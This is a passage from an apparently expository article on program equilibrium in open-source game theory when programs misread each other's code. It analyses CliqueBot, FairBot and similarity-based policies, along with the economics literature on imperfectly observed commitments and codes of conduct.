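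CliqueBot does worse than ε-grounded FairBot with this error, since it always defects when any symbol is wrong. If one text in a hundred has the wrong action, CliqueBot cooperates 99% of the time and ε-grounded FairBot about 99.5%. ε-grounded FairBot gets this small advantage without recognising the error. It treats the altered text exactly as it should treat a program that someone had really written that way.

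Proof-based programs can react more harshly to a misreading. If the link swaps C and D everywhere in DupocBot's code, the result is CupodBot, which defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects and otherwise cooperates. Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues showed that in their proof system, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length.

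The argument uses the symmetry between the labels C and D. Swapping them throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so a program and its swapped version must play opposite actions against each other. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it must defect against its swapped version, which cooperates.

A DupocBot that reads its twin with the labels swapped therefore defects. The text it read would have cooperated with it, but DupocBot can't find a proof of that. So a program's acceptance set can exclude even a text that would cooperate with it.

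### When it still pays to submit CliqueBot

Suppose Rose and Bill both submit CliqueBot. With a false-alarm rate of η, each program cooperates with probability 1 − η. If Bill switches to DefectBot, he saves the cost c(1 − η). Rose's CliqueBot now cooperates only when it reads DefectBot as its own text, which happens at rate φ. Bill has no reason to switch if the cooperation he loses is worth at least as much as the cost he saves:

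```
b(1 − η − φ) ≥ c(1 − η)
```

This is the deterrence condition. It is easier to use when rearranged:

```
(b − c)(1 − η) ≥ bφ
```

The left side is Bill's payoff with CliqueBot and the right side is his payoff with DefectBot. In this game the condition is 2(1 − η) ≥ 3φ. The results for equal error rates are:

| η = φ | Both programs cooperate | Bill's payoff with CliqueBot | Bill's payoff with DefectBot |
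|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 90% | 1.9 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 64% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 36% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1 | 1.5 |

The two payoffs are equal when 40% of readings are wrong, so a pair of CliqueBots is still an equilibrium at that error rate. A program can therefore preserve the incentive to cooperate under heavy error even if it has no robustness to different opponents.

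For other payoffs, the limit on equal error rates is (b − c)/(2b − c). If the benefit of cooperation, b, is ten times its cost, c, the limit is about 0.47. If the benefit is only 10% more than the cost, the limit is about 0.08. The limit never reaches 0.5, because at that error rate CliqueBot is as likely to accept a defector as a copy, so reading the opponent's text tells it nothing.

If CliqueBot never accepts a defector, the condition holds for any η below 1, even when the programs rarely cooperate. With η = 0.9, they both cooperate in only 1% of games, but each player still averages 0.2 and would get 0 by switching to DefectBot. If instead there are no false alarms, the programs always cooperate, but a player does better by switching to DefectBot once φ exceeds 2/3.

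The relevant φ is for the best defecting program available to Bill, which need not be DefectBot. If he can write a defecting program that CliqueBot always reads as its own text, φ is 1 and the condition fails.

### Accepting more texts

CliqueBot can easily reduce its false alarms by accepting texts that nearly match its own, but such a text could belong to a defector.

Suppose a program is 100 characters long and the channel replaces each character with a random one 1% of the time. A copy arrives intact only 37% of the time. Rose therefore uses a tolerant CliqueBot, which accepts any text that differs from its own in at most a given number of characters. Bill can submit an exact copy, or he can change one letter from C to D, which makes the program always defect.

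| Differences allowed | False alarms η | False matches φ | Bill's payoff with a copy | Bill's payoff with the altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 1.47 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 1.84 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 1.96 | 2.77 |

(The false-match rates leave out the tiny chance that the channel turns the D back into a C.)

Allowing one difference doubles the payoff when both players submit copies, and Bill still has no reason to cheat. Allowing two differences makes the copies cooperate more often, but Bill then gains by submitting the altered copy. A test that measured only how often the copies cooperate would rank the most tolerant version highest, even though it gives Bill the most to gain from cheating.

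The best tolerance depends on the channel. With exact reading, a program that allows one difference always accepts the altered copy, so Bill gets 3 by cheating instead of 2 by submitting a true copy. Random errors make cheating less likely to succeed, because the altered copy already contains the one difference allowed and any further error makes the program reject it. For a text of this length, Bill no longer gains by cheating once the channel misreads more than about 0.5% of characters. A program can therefore be an equilibrium with noisy reading even if it isn't one with exact reading.

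A program can widen its acceptance set without accepting more defectors. For example, if it removes all spaces before it compares the texts, it avoids false alarms from stray spaces and accepts no new defectors, because spaces don't affect what a program does. A program that judges its opponent's behaviour gets this benefit for every change that doesn't affect behaviour.

But judging behaviour can also produce false alarms and false matches, even if every text is exact. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, describes several attempts to recognise "nice" programs, meaning programs that don't exploit an opponent they expect to cooperate. The first was to check whether the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot. An exploiter can pass this test by cooperating with programs that ignore their input and defecting against all others.

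The next idea was for the inspecting program to edit the opponent's code, replacing every simulation with the answer "cooperate", and then check whether the edited program can still defect. An exploiter can get around this by simulating its opponent against DefectBot and defecting if the simulation returns defection. The edit replaces that simulation with "cooperate", so the exploiter passes the check.

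The proposed remedy is to replace only those simulations in which the opponent runs the inspecting program against the opponent itself. This catches the exploiter, but two copies of the inspecting program still defect against each other, because they don't simulate their opponents and the edit has nothing to replace. A broader edit could fix this by also replacing inspections of modified code, but then another exploiter could pass by rewriting its opponent's code to "always defect" and inspecting the result.

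### ε-grounded FairBot reads its opponent as DefectBot

Suppose ε = 0.05 and each program reads its opponent as DefectBot 1% of the time. The simulations inside each program work correctly. ε-grounded FairBot cooperates immediately with probability 0.05, and otherwise it defects only if it has misread the opponent. Its probability of cooperating is therefore

```
1 − (1 − ε)η = 1 − 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.9905
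```

Rose and Bill each average 1.981. Bill would average 1.97 if he switched to CooperateBot and 0.15 if he switched to DefectBot, so he would do worse with either. If ε-grounded FairBot also mistook DefectBot for a cooperator, at the same rate η, Bill would start to gain from switching to DefectBot when η reached about 0.39. The limit for CliqueBot was 0.4, so the two programs deter switching to DefectBot about equally well at a given error rate.

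The pair isn't quite an equilibrium, though. When Bill's program reads DefectBot, its coin flip still makes it cooperate 5% of the time. This case never arises between twins that read each other exactly. Rose's program never simulates it, so cooperating there lowers Bill's payoff and brings him no benefit. He could gain 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 per game with a program that cooperates when it reads Rose's program and always defects when it reads DefectBot. The gain is so small that writing the new program would hardly be worth the trouble.

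Misreading does much more damage if the simulated programs also misread each other, for example because every run fetches the opponent's file again. The probability of cooperating then satisfies x = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − η)x, so x = ε/(ε + η − εη), which is about 0.84. A chain of simulations averages 19 steps, and an error at any step makes it end in defection. Rose and Bill each get 1.68 on average. If Bill switches to CooperateBot, which doesn't read its opponent, only Rose's program can misread, and Bill gets 1.97 on average. The original pair is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and once Bill has switched, Rose can get 3 by switching to DefectBot. In this game, CooperateBot is the better reply for any error rate above 0, as long as ε + η − εη is below 2/3. A larger ε shortens the chain and raises the rate of cooperation, to 0.96 for ε = 0.2, but it also raises what DefectBot gets when it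 is read correctly, from 0.15 to 0.6.

CliqueBot avoids these problems because its equilibrium is strict, so a small error can't make another program do better against it. Against ε-grounded FairBot, CooperateBot does as well as another copy of FairBot when the programs read each other without error, so a small error is enough to break the tie.

### Harmless errors can still create an incentive to cheat

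Even stray spaces can break a tie of this kind. Suppose Rose submits ε-grounded FairBot and the link again adds a space to one file in twenty. Bill submits a program that accepts only the clean text of Rose's program:

```
if opponent_text == clean text of Rose's program: cooperate
else: defect
```

Rose's program runs Bill's on its own source code, which contains no stray space, so the simulation always returns cooperation and Rose's program always cooperates. (This assumes that any space the link adds to Bill's file doesn't change what his program does.) But Bill's real program reads Rose's source code through the link, and in 5% of games it finds a stray space and defects. Bill averages 3 − 0.95 = 2.05, more than the 2 he would get with ε-grounded FairBot, and Rose averages 1.85.

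In the earlier payoff formula, y is now 1 for the simulated opponent and x is 0.95 for the real one. Two ε-grounded FairBots would cooperate in every game despite the spaces, but each could gain 0.05 by switching programs, so they are not in equilibrium. The spaces reduce CliqueBot's cooperation to 95% but leave its equilibrium intact.

Duclaux and colleagues make the related point that testing programs as black boxes can deter cheating only if a program can't tell the test inputs from the inputs it gets in the real interaction. Bill's program can tell them apart because only the real interaction contains stray spaces.

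Rose can fix this by changing her program so that, before the simulation, it adds a stray space to its own source code 5% of the time. Bill's program then defects equally often in the simulation and in the game. Rose's program cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9525, and Bill gets only 1.91. If both players use the corrected program, they still cooperate in every game, because the added spaces don't affect that program's behavior. To make this fix, Rose needs to know which errors the link makes and how often.

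### FairBot's proof no longer guarantees safety

FairBot's guarantee against exploitation no longer holds when either program misreads the other. FairBot's proof is still correct for the text it read, but the real opponent can defect.

For example, if the outdated register lists Bill's DefectBot as FairBot one time in ten, Rose's FairBot proves in those games that the listed program cooperates, so it cooperates. Rose gets −1 in those games and averages −0.1 overall, while Bill averages 0.3. If the register were always correct, both would get 0.

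FairBot can also lose when it reads its opponent correctly. Suppose Rose and Bill both submit FairBot, and each program misreads the other as DefectBot 1% of the time. In about 1% of games, Rose's program reads Bill's correctly and cooperates, but Bill's misreads hers as DefectBot and defects. Rose gets −1 although her program made no error. Bill suffers the same loss equally often, and both average 1.98 per game.

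This error leaves the two FairBots in equilibrium, provided they accept defectors less than 66% of the time. FairBot has no coin flip, so it never cooperates after reading DefectBot, and Bill can't get the small gain that was possible against ε-grounded FairBot. When the error is stray spaces, however, Bill's program that accepts only clean text also gains 0.05 against FairBot, because FairBot's proof covers only the clean source code.

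Duclaux and colleagues note the same loss of safety in the version of DupocBot that receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's text. This version adds up the probabilities of the programs that it can prove would cooperate if they knew exactly which program they faced, and it cooperates if the total reaches the threshold α. The proofs are correct for every program in the total, but the real opponent may not be one of them. Suppose α is 0.8 and Rose's program receives the belief "90% DupocBot, 10% DefectBot" whichever of the two Bill submits. Rose's program then cooperates whenever Bill submits DefectBot. Raising α above 0.9 prevents this but also makes two DupocBots defect against each other.

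Limited computing time can have a similar effect even when both texts are exact. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which runs its opponent for up to one second, copies the result, and defects if there is none. The inspecting program correctly classifies BudgetBot as nice and cooperates, but BudgetBot defects if simulating the inspecting program takes more than a second. According to the post, BudgetBot can run out of time just as easily against ε-grounded FairBot.

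FairBot could look for a stronger proof that its opponent cooperates on every text the channel might deliver in place of FairBot's own. If the only possible errors are stray spaces, this excludes Bill's program that accepts only clean text. If the channel can also deliver DefectBot's text, the opponent has to cooperate even when it reads DefectBot. CooperateBot passes this test, but FairBot doesn't, since it defects whenever it reads DefectBot. A program that required this proof would therefore cooperate with CooperateBot and defect against FairBot.

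## Theorems on equilibrium when commitments are seen with error

A small reading error breaks the equilibrium between some pairs of programs but not others. In the 1990s, economists studied a simpler version of this problem, in which a player commits to an action before others choose, such as a firm that fixes its output before its rival does. Moving first is often an advantage if the rival sees the choice and has to adapt to it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the rival's observation removes this advantage.

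### Bagwell's example

Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example with the payoffs below. A leader chooses action A or B, and then a follower also chooses A or B. The leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Follower plays A | Follower plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays A** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays B** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Whatever the follower does, the leader gets 1 more from B than from A. The follower does best to match the leader. If they choose at the same time, both therefore play B and get 4. If the follower sees the leader's choice before making hers, she matches it, so the leader plays A and gets 5 instead of the 4 he would get from B.

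If the follower misreads the leader's choice 1% of the time, the only equilibrium without randomisation is the one in which both play B. In an equilibrium where the leader always played A, the follower would know that any reading of B was an error, so she would play A whatever she read. But the leader could then switch to B without changing her reply and get 6 instead of 5, so no such equilibrium exists. The same reasoning works for any error rate above 0, as long as either reading can follow either action.

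Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on leaving out mixed equilibria, in which players randomise. If the leader sometimes plays B, a reading of B might be correct, so the follower has a reason to respond to it.

The numbers for a 1% error rate show how this works. Let the leader play A with probability 0.99. When the follower reads B, there are two explanations:

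```
leader played A, follower misread:         0.99 × 0.01
leader played B, follower read correctly:  0.01 × 0.99
```

They are equally likely, and in that case both replies give the follower the same average payoff. She can therefore randomise. Suppose she always plays A when she reads A, and plays A with probability d when she reads B. The leader's average payoffs are then:

```
from A:  3 + 2(0.99 + 0.01d)
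from B:  4 + 2(0.01 + 0.99d)
```

They are equal when d is about 0.49, so the leader is willing to randomise too. He averages about 4.99, almost the 5 he would get if the follower saw his commitment without error.

Turocy computed all the equilibria at this error rate. Besides the one with a high probability of A and the one in which both play B, there is a third in which the leader rarely plays A. The first exists whenever the follower's reading is right at least three quarters of the time or at most a quarter of the time, since a reading that is usually wrong is as informative as one that is usually right.

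Van Damme and Hurkens show that when the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the equilibrium of the game without noise. They also describe a theory of equilibrium selection that selects this mixed equilibrium. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, prove a more general but weaker result for games with several leaders and followers. Except for special combinations of payoffs, at least one equilibrium outcome of the game without noise is close to an equilibrium outcome of the game with small noise.

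In the mixed equilibrium, the leader has to choose the worse action at exactly the rate at which the follower misreads, and the follower has to let 49% of apparent violations pass, though she gains nothing by choosing that number over any other. Block and Levine (2012), in *Codes of Conduct, Private Information, and Repeated Games*, doubt that people play equilibria of this kind, which depend on finely tuned indifference. They are discussing repeated games, but the objection applies here as well.

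A cost of observing the leader can remove the value of commitment, just as noise can. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if the follower has to pay even a small amount to observe the leader, equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are the same as if she couldn't observe him at all. In the example, a follower who is sure that the leader plays A doesn't pay to look, so the leader switches to B. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value if players are less than fully rational, for instance if they sometimes make mistakes, but less often when they would lose more by them.

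### Why programs can escape Bagwell's argument

Bagwell's follower chooses her action after she gets the signal, so she can dismiss it if it doesn't fit what she expects. A submitted program can't do this unless its author wrote that response into it. In an equilibrium between two CliqueBots, both authors know that any stray space comes from the link, but CliqueBot still defects when it reads one.

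Fixing the response in advance isn't enough if the leader can't see it, because choosing a rule in secret has the same effect as choosing after the signal. Suppose Bagwell's follower writes down the rule "play whatever I read" before the leader moves. With a 1% error rate, the leader averages 4.98 from A and 4.02 from B, so he prefers A. But if he can't see her rule, she can replace it with "always play A" and raise her payoff from 1.99 to 2. The leader then does better with B, and the original argument applies again.

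In a program game, the opponent's program also reads the rule. If Rose removes CliqueBot's reaction to stray spaces, she changes its text, and Bill's CliqueBot will usually defect against the new version. She would gain nothing by being more forgiving towards a true copy anyway, since cooperating always lowers her payoff by 1. Bill's program responds to changes in hers, which keeps her from removing the reaction altogether or defecting outright.

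Bagwell's argument therefore still applies to any part of a program that a player can change without affecting the opponent's behaviour. For example, ε-grounded FairBot flips a coin when it reads DefectBot. Bill could profitably remove that coin flip because Rose's program never simulated that case.

A penalty for reading also affects the two kinds of program differently. Suppose that all readings are exact, but a player loses 0.01 if their program reads its opponent. Replacing CliqueBot with a program that doesn't read avoids the penalty but loses the opponent's cooperation, so the CliqueBots remain in equilibrium. Replacing ε-grounded FairBot with CooperateBot avoids the penalty and keeps the cooperation, so the two FairBots are no longer in equilibrium.

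### Gauthier's translucent agents

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier considered imperfect recognition before Bagwell did. He asked whether it is rational to become someone who keeps agreements even when breaking them would be to his advantage. A *straightforward maximizer* breaks an agreement whenever that serves his interests. A *constrained maximizer* keeps agreements with people he takes to be constrained maximizers too, and defects against the rest.

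If people could see each other's dispositions perfectly, constrained maximizers would cooperate only among themselves, much as CliqueBots or FairBots do. Gauthier assumes only that people are *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. Koons (1994) restates the central step of the argument as the claim that a person is more likely to pass for a constrained maximizer if he is one. Passing for one gives him access to cooperation that others would refuse a known cheat.

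Whether this makes constraint worthwhile depends on how the chance of mutual recognition compares with the chance of being exploited. For the exchange game, let

- m be the probability that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate, with both defecting otherwise;
- e be the probability that a constrained maximizer fails to recognise a straightforward one and cooperates with him;
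- r be the share of constrained maximizers among the people one might meet.

Two straightforward maximizers both defect and get 0. The average payoffs are therefore

```
constrained maximizer:      2rm − (1 − r)e
straightforward maximizer:  3re
```

and constraint pays more when

```
m/e  >  3/2 + (1 − r)/(2r)
```

If everyone else is constrained, r is 1 and the condition is m > 1.5e. This is the deterrence condition for CliqueBot with m in place of 1 − η and e in place of φ. The condition becomes stricter as constrained people become rarer, because a constrained maximizer meets more people who might exploit him and fewer who will cooperate. Mutual recognition has to be more than twice as likely as exploitation if half the population is constrained, and more than six times as likely if only a tenth is.

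With m = 0.6 and e = 0.2, for example, constraint is advantageous only if more than a quarter of the population is already constrained. A test for program equilibrium misses this dependence on the population because it holds the opponent's program fixed and checks only whether one player would gain by switching.

Gauthier's argument assumes translucency, and it works only to the extent that a person's disposition affects how he appears to others, whether he likes it or not. A straightforward maximizer has an incentive to learn to look constrained. If he succeeds completely, a constrained maximizer cooperates with him as readily as with another constrained maximizer. Then e is as large as m, so the ratio is at most 1 and the condition fails for every value of r.

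In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2014) use Halpern and Pass's later, more formal version of translucency to explain why people in experiments often cooperate when defecting would earn them more.

### Codes of conduct

Economists have also modelled involuntary signals of intention. Block and Levine (2015), in *Codes of Conduct, Private Information and Repeated Games*, point out that poker would be different if nobody could guess from an opponent's face that he was bluffing. Their model extends one that Levine and Pesendorfer published in 2007 for two players in identical positions. Levine and Pesendorfer studied evolution, in which a strategy has an advantage if it can recognise copies of itself, help them and harm its rivals.

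In Block and Levine's version, each player chooses a *code of conduct*, which specifies what every player should do after each signal he might receive. Because Rose's code contains instructions for Bill as well as for herself, the two can follow the same code even if they have different roles, such as buyer and seller.

The game proceeds as follows:

1. All players choose their codes at the same time, and each commits to following his own.
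2. Each player receives a private signal. The probabilities of the signals depend on the codes that the players chose.
3. Each player takes the action that his own code prescribes for the signal he received.

If r is the list of chosen codes and y the list of signals, player i's average payoff is

```
U_i(r) = sum over y of  π(y | r) × u_i(actions that the codes in r prescribe after y)
```

Here π(y | r) is the probability of the signals and u_i is the payoff in the underlying game. A player who changes his code can change his own action, but he also changes the signals that others are likely to receive about him. The observation channel K(s | q) describes this second effect for programs, but here the signal need not be a text.

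Submitted programs are a special case of the model. *A folk theorem with codes of conduct and communication* (Block and Levine, 2016) gives a Windows command-line program that compares its own file with the opponent's and agrees to trade only if the two are identical. The program is a working CliqueBot, and the trading game is the same as the exchange game.

With perfect signals, Block and Levine obtain a folk theorem by the same method as Tennenholtz. They also show that in larger groups, players don't all need to observe each other, as long as at least two others detect each violation and can announce it publicly. If there were only one witness, the violator could accuse the witness in return, and the other players wouldn't know whom to punish.

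### How accurate the signals have to be

Block and Levine's 2015 paper illustrates noisy signals with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one player defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. Cooperating costs a player c = 1 and gives the other b = 5, with 1 added to every payoff.

Each player receives one of two signals, "same code" or "different code". The code under study is to cooperate on the first and defect on the second. If the codes are the same, a player wrongly receives "different code" with probability p, which is the false-alarm rate η. If they differ, he correctly receives it with probability q, which is 1 − φ. A player who follows the code averages 5 − 4p when the other does too, and a player who always defects averages 6 − 5q. The code is therefore an equilibrium when

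```
q ≥ 1/5 + (4/5)p
```

The deterrence condition gives exactly this inequality for b = 5 and c = 1. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the signal has to expose only 24% of defectors. With b = 3 and c = 1, it has to expose about 37%, because cooperation brings less and a player has less to lose.

As with CliqueBot, the incentive to cooperate remains even when signals are poor, although the code defects on evidence of *any* other code, including one that always cooperates.

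The example may make detection easier than it is in practice, because it uses the same q for every different code. When programs read each other's text, some changes are much harder to notice than others, as with the tolerant CliqueBots, so the relevant q is the one for the defecting code that is hardest to detect.

### Weak signals in a long game

If q is below a fifth, players can't sustain cooperation in a single game of Block and Levine's example, even without false alarms. If they play the game many times, much weaker signals can be enough. Suppose both players use the following code for T rounds, where T is at least 2. After the signal "same code", the code cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for good. After "different code", it defects in every round.

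The best way to cheat is to cooperate until the last round and defect there. If the signal doesn't expose the cheater, he gets 5T + 1, which is 1 more than he would get by following the code. If it does, his opponent defects from the start and he gets only T − 1. Without false alarms, cheating therefore doesn't pay when

```
q ≥ 1/(4T + 2)
```

With two rounds, the signal has to expose a cheater 10% of the time. With ten rounds, about 2.4% is enough, and with a hundred, about 0.25%. The cheater still gains only 1, but he risks losing the benefits of cooperation in all the earlier rounds.

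Block and Levine's main theorem extends this idea to long games in which players also observe each other's *actions* only through private, noisy signals. It builds on a 1991 result by Fudenberg and Levine about approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. Block and Levine use weak signals about codes to turn these approximate equilibria into strict ones.

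The theorem requires some way to detect a change of code. For each player i, there must be another player j who can receive signals that incriminate i. If everyone follows the same code, j receives one of these signals with probability at most E. If i switches to any other code, that probability rises by at least D. The theorem allows any D above 0.

The other requirements concern the underlying game. The target payoffs must give each player more than he would get if all the players punished each other, and any profitable deviation from the intended actions must change what somebody observes. With three or more players, everyone must also be able to send messages to everyone else through his actions, even if one other player tries to interfere. If all the requirements are met, the players are patient enough and the game is long enough, some codes of conduct form a strict equilibrium with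 payoffs as close to the target as desired.

The proof has four main steps:

1. Take an approximate equilibrium whose payoffs are close to the target. A player can gain at most ε by deviating from it.
2. For each player, construct another approximate equilibrium that costs him a small amount P and leaves the others almost as well off as before.
3. Begin the game with a phase in which players can report a violation through their actions. A player who receives an incriminating signal reports it with a small probability ρ, and the others then switch to the violator's punishment.
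4. Choose ρ so that the expected punishment exceeds the gain from cheating.

Leaving out some smaller terms, the last step needs

```
ρDP > ε + Kρ²
```

The left side is the extra punishment a violator can expect. The term Kρ² accounts for cases where several players are due for punishment at once, and K depends on the number of players and the range of payoffs. A suitable ρ exists if (DP)² is greater than 4Kε.

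Block and Levine make P at least as large as the cube root of ε, which shrinks much more slowly than ε does. If the gain is 0.001, the punishment is at least 0.1, which is 100 times as large, and if the gain is 0.000001, the punishment is at least 0.01, which is 10,000 times as large. For any fixed D, the punishment outweighs the gain once ε is small enough, so the theorem places no lower limit on how weak the signals can be.

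The theorem may require an extremely long game. For two players with payoffs between 0 and 6, the formula in the proof gives K = 2,688. If cheating raises the probability of incriminating signals by 10 percentage points and the punishment is 0.5, the proof requires the gain from cheating to be below about 0.0000002 per round. This bound is sufficient, and a more careful proof might relax it a great deal. But the theorem shows only that weak signals can be enough in principle, not that they would be enough in the few rounds that people or programs usually play.

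### Deviations that the opponent can't detect

Block and Levine assume that every change of code has some effect on the signals. Duclaux and colleagues study the case where some changes have none. The opponent cannot distinguish two programs if the transparency map turns them into the same belief.

A player has *undetectable deviations* if he can always change what his program does without changing how it looks. More precisely, for every program π that he might submit, every belief μ that his program might receive, and every action x, there is a program ρ that meets two conditions:

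- the opponent receives the same belief about ρ as about π;
- ρ plays x when it receives μ.

For example, suppose all programs are 100 characters long. A program always cooperates if its last character is C, always defects if it is D, and otherwise runs normally. The link delivers the first 99 characters perfectly but never the last one. Each player can then make any program cooperate or defect by changing its last character, which the opponent never sees.

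Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual defection remains. ("Pure" means that the players don't randomise over which program to submit.)

The proof is short. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium, and let Rose's action be a.

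1. Let x be the action that would give Bill the highest payoff against a.
2. Since Bill has undetectable deviations, he can submit a program that looks the same as his current one and plays x on the belief it receives about Rose's program.
3. Rose's program receives the same belief as before, so it still plays a.
4. Bill can't gain by switching, because the programs are in equilibrium. His current action must therefore already be a best reply to a.
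5. The same argument applies to Rose, so the two actions form a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

Conversely, any pure Nash equilibrium of the original game is also a program equilibrium if both players submit programs that ignore their input and play the equilibrium actions.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fails even if only Bill has undetectable deviations and his program reads Rose's perfectly. By steps 1 to 4, he defects in any pure equilibrium. Rose then gets −1 if her program cooperates, but she can get at least 0 by submitting DefectBot, so she defects too.

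A player has undetectable deviations only if every group of programs that look alike to the opponent contains at least one program for each action. A player with eight programs and two actions therefore has none if the opponent can distinguish more than four groups. Under exact reading, each program is in a group of its own, so neither player has undetectable deviations. Groups of two or more programs don't guarantee undetectable deviations, since all the programs in a group might act the same.

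Duclaux and colleagues compare their theorem with Holmström's *informativeness principle* from contract theory. An employer who can't watch an employee may want to base pay on an additional measurement, but only if it reveals something about the employee's effort that the results don't already show. Similarly, more information about an opponent's program helps deterrence only if it reveals something about what the program does. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether a more informative transparency map always preserves the equilibria of a less informative one. A more detailed belief can expose a cheat, but it can also change how a cooperative program responds.

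The theorem doesn't cover equilibria in which players randomise over programs, and van Damme and Hurkens's reply to Bagwell shows that these can matter. But randomising doesn't restore cooperation when a program's hidden last character alone determines its action. Whatever mixture of programs the opponent uses, a player who ends their program with D leaves the opponent's behaviour unchanged and gets a higher payoff than by cooperating.

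The transparency maps are also deterministic, so the same program always produces the same belief. They can describe *coarse* reading, in which different programs look alike, but not random errors that occur in only some games. With an observation channel, a deviation is undetectable if the defecting program produces each possible text with the same probability as the cooperative program it replaces. The proof still works in that case, because the opponent is as likely to cooperate as before. Random errors also allow intermediate cases, where switching to defection makes incriminating texts more likely but not certain. The deterrence condition then determines whether the difference is large enough to deter defection.

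### Conduct has to change the signal

The amount of information in a signal is a poor guide to whether it can support cooperation. The link that hides only the last character delivers 99% of every program but can't support cooperation. A link that reports only whether the text is CliqueBot's conveys a single bit, which is enough for two CliqueBots to cooperate in equilibrium because neither player can start defecting without changing the answer from yes to no.

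Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma can be an equilibrium only if a player who switches to defection makes his opponent less likely to cooperate, which requires the signal about him to change too. Gauthier assumes this connection between player and signal when he makes his agents translucent, and Block and Levine assume it when they require D to be above 0. Diversity robustness doesn't provide it. A diversity-robust program responds well to many different texts when it reads them exactly, but it doesn't affect whether the text it reads changes when the opponent's real program does.

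Suppose Rose and Bill look up each other's programs in a register. The register lists their original programs correctly, but if a player switches programs, it shows the new one only with probability d and otherwise still shows the old one. If d is 0, Bill can replace any cooperative program with DefectBot and get 3 instead of 2, no matter how many kinds of opponent Rose's program can cooperate with.

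With two CliqueBots, Bill's payoff from switching to DefectBot is 3(1 − d), so he gains nothing by switching if d is at least 1/3. Two FairBots need the same accuracy. Two ε-grounded FairBots with ε = 0.05 need d to be at least 0.351, because Rose's program still cooperates 5% of the time when the register correctly lists DefectBot. Both kinds of FairBot cooperate with a much wider range of programs than CliqueBot does, but neither can deter defection with a less accurate register than CliqueBot needs.

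## Computer experiments with noisy or partial information about the opponent

The calculations so far took the error rates η and φ as given. Two research groups instead specified what a program learns about its opponent, worked out which programs are then in equilibrium, and ran computer experiments to see whether learning or selection leads to cooperation. A program receives a single noisy number in one study and a list of probabilities in the other.

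### Cooperating with similar policies

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), each player submits a *policy* that chooses an action based on one number, which indicates how different the two policies are. The policy never reads the opponent's text. A trusted mediator might supply the number, or the policies might be able to detect that they came from the same code base.

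The simplest policies have a single parameter, a threshold θ:

```
if measured difference <= θ: cooperate
else: defect
```

If Rose and Bill submit the thresholds θ_R and θ_B, each policy receives

```
measured difference = |θ_R − θ_B| + Z
```

where Z is a random error, drawn separately for each policy. Suppose Z is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, the measured difference never exceeds the threshold, and both policies always cooperate. The table shows what happens in the exchange game if Bill lowers his threshold while Rose keeps hers at 1.

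| Bill's threshold | Bill cooperates | Rose cooperates | Bill's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 1.9 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

When Bill lowers his threshold by Δ, his policy becomes stricter, and it also measures a larger difference. His probability of cooperating therefore falls by 2Δ, while Rose's falls by only Δ. He saves 2Δc and loses Δb, so the change doesn't pay if

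```
b ≥ 2c
```

Raising the threshold doesn't help him either. It makes his policy more lenient but increases the difference by the same amount, so he cooperates as often as before, and Rose cooperates less.

The same reasoning works if both players choose any other threshold between 0 and 1, though the policies then cooperate less often. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with this noise and b ≥ 2c, the only other equilibria between threshold policies are those in which both players always defect.

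CliqueBot requires only b > c when it reads the opponent's program exactly. Similarity with uniform noise requires more than this, because Bill can defect a little more without looking very different. If b were 1.5, lowering his threshold from 1 to 0.9 would raise his payoff from 0.5 to 0.55.

### Which errors the policies tolerate

In this model, the size of the errors does not affect how much cooperation is possible. If the errors double, the players can double their thresholds, and every policy cooperates as often as before. This works because the model puts no limit on how different two policies can be. If programs could differ only by a limited amount, strong enough noise would hide any difference between them.

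Removing the noise makes tolerance unsafe. If Rose keeps her threshold of 1 and Bill submits 0.4, the measured difference is 0.6, so Rose cooperates while Bill defects and gets 3. Without noise, two equal thresholds are a cooperative equilibrium only if both are 0, so that each policy accepts only an exact match. The tolerant CliqueBot had the same weakness under exact reading.

How often the policies can cooperate also depends on the shape of the noise. If the errors follow a normal distribution and b is 2c, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the common threshold can't lie above the distribution's peak, so each policy cooperates at most half the time. In the exchange game b is 3c, and comparing Bill's gain and loss in the same way gives a limit about 1.7 standard deviations above the peak. At that limit, each policy cooperates about 96% of the time. If the noise has no upper limit, full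 cooperation is impossible, because a policy that always cooperated would have to ignore the number.

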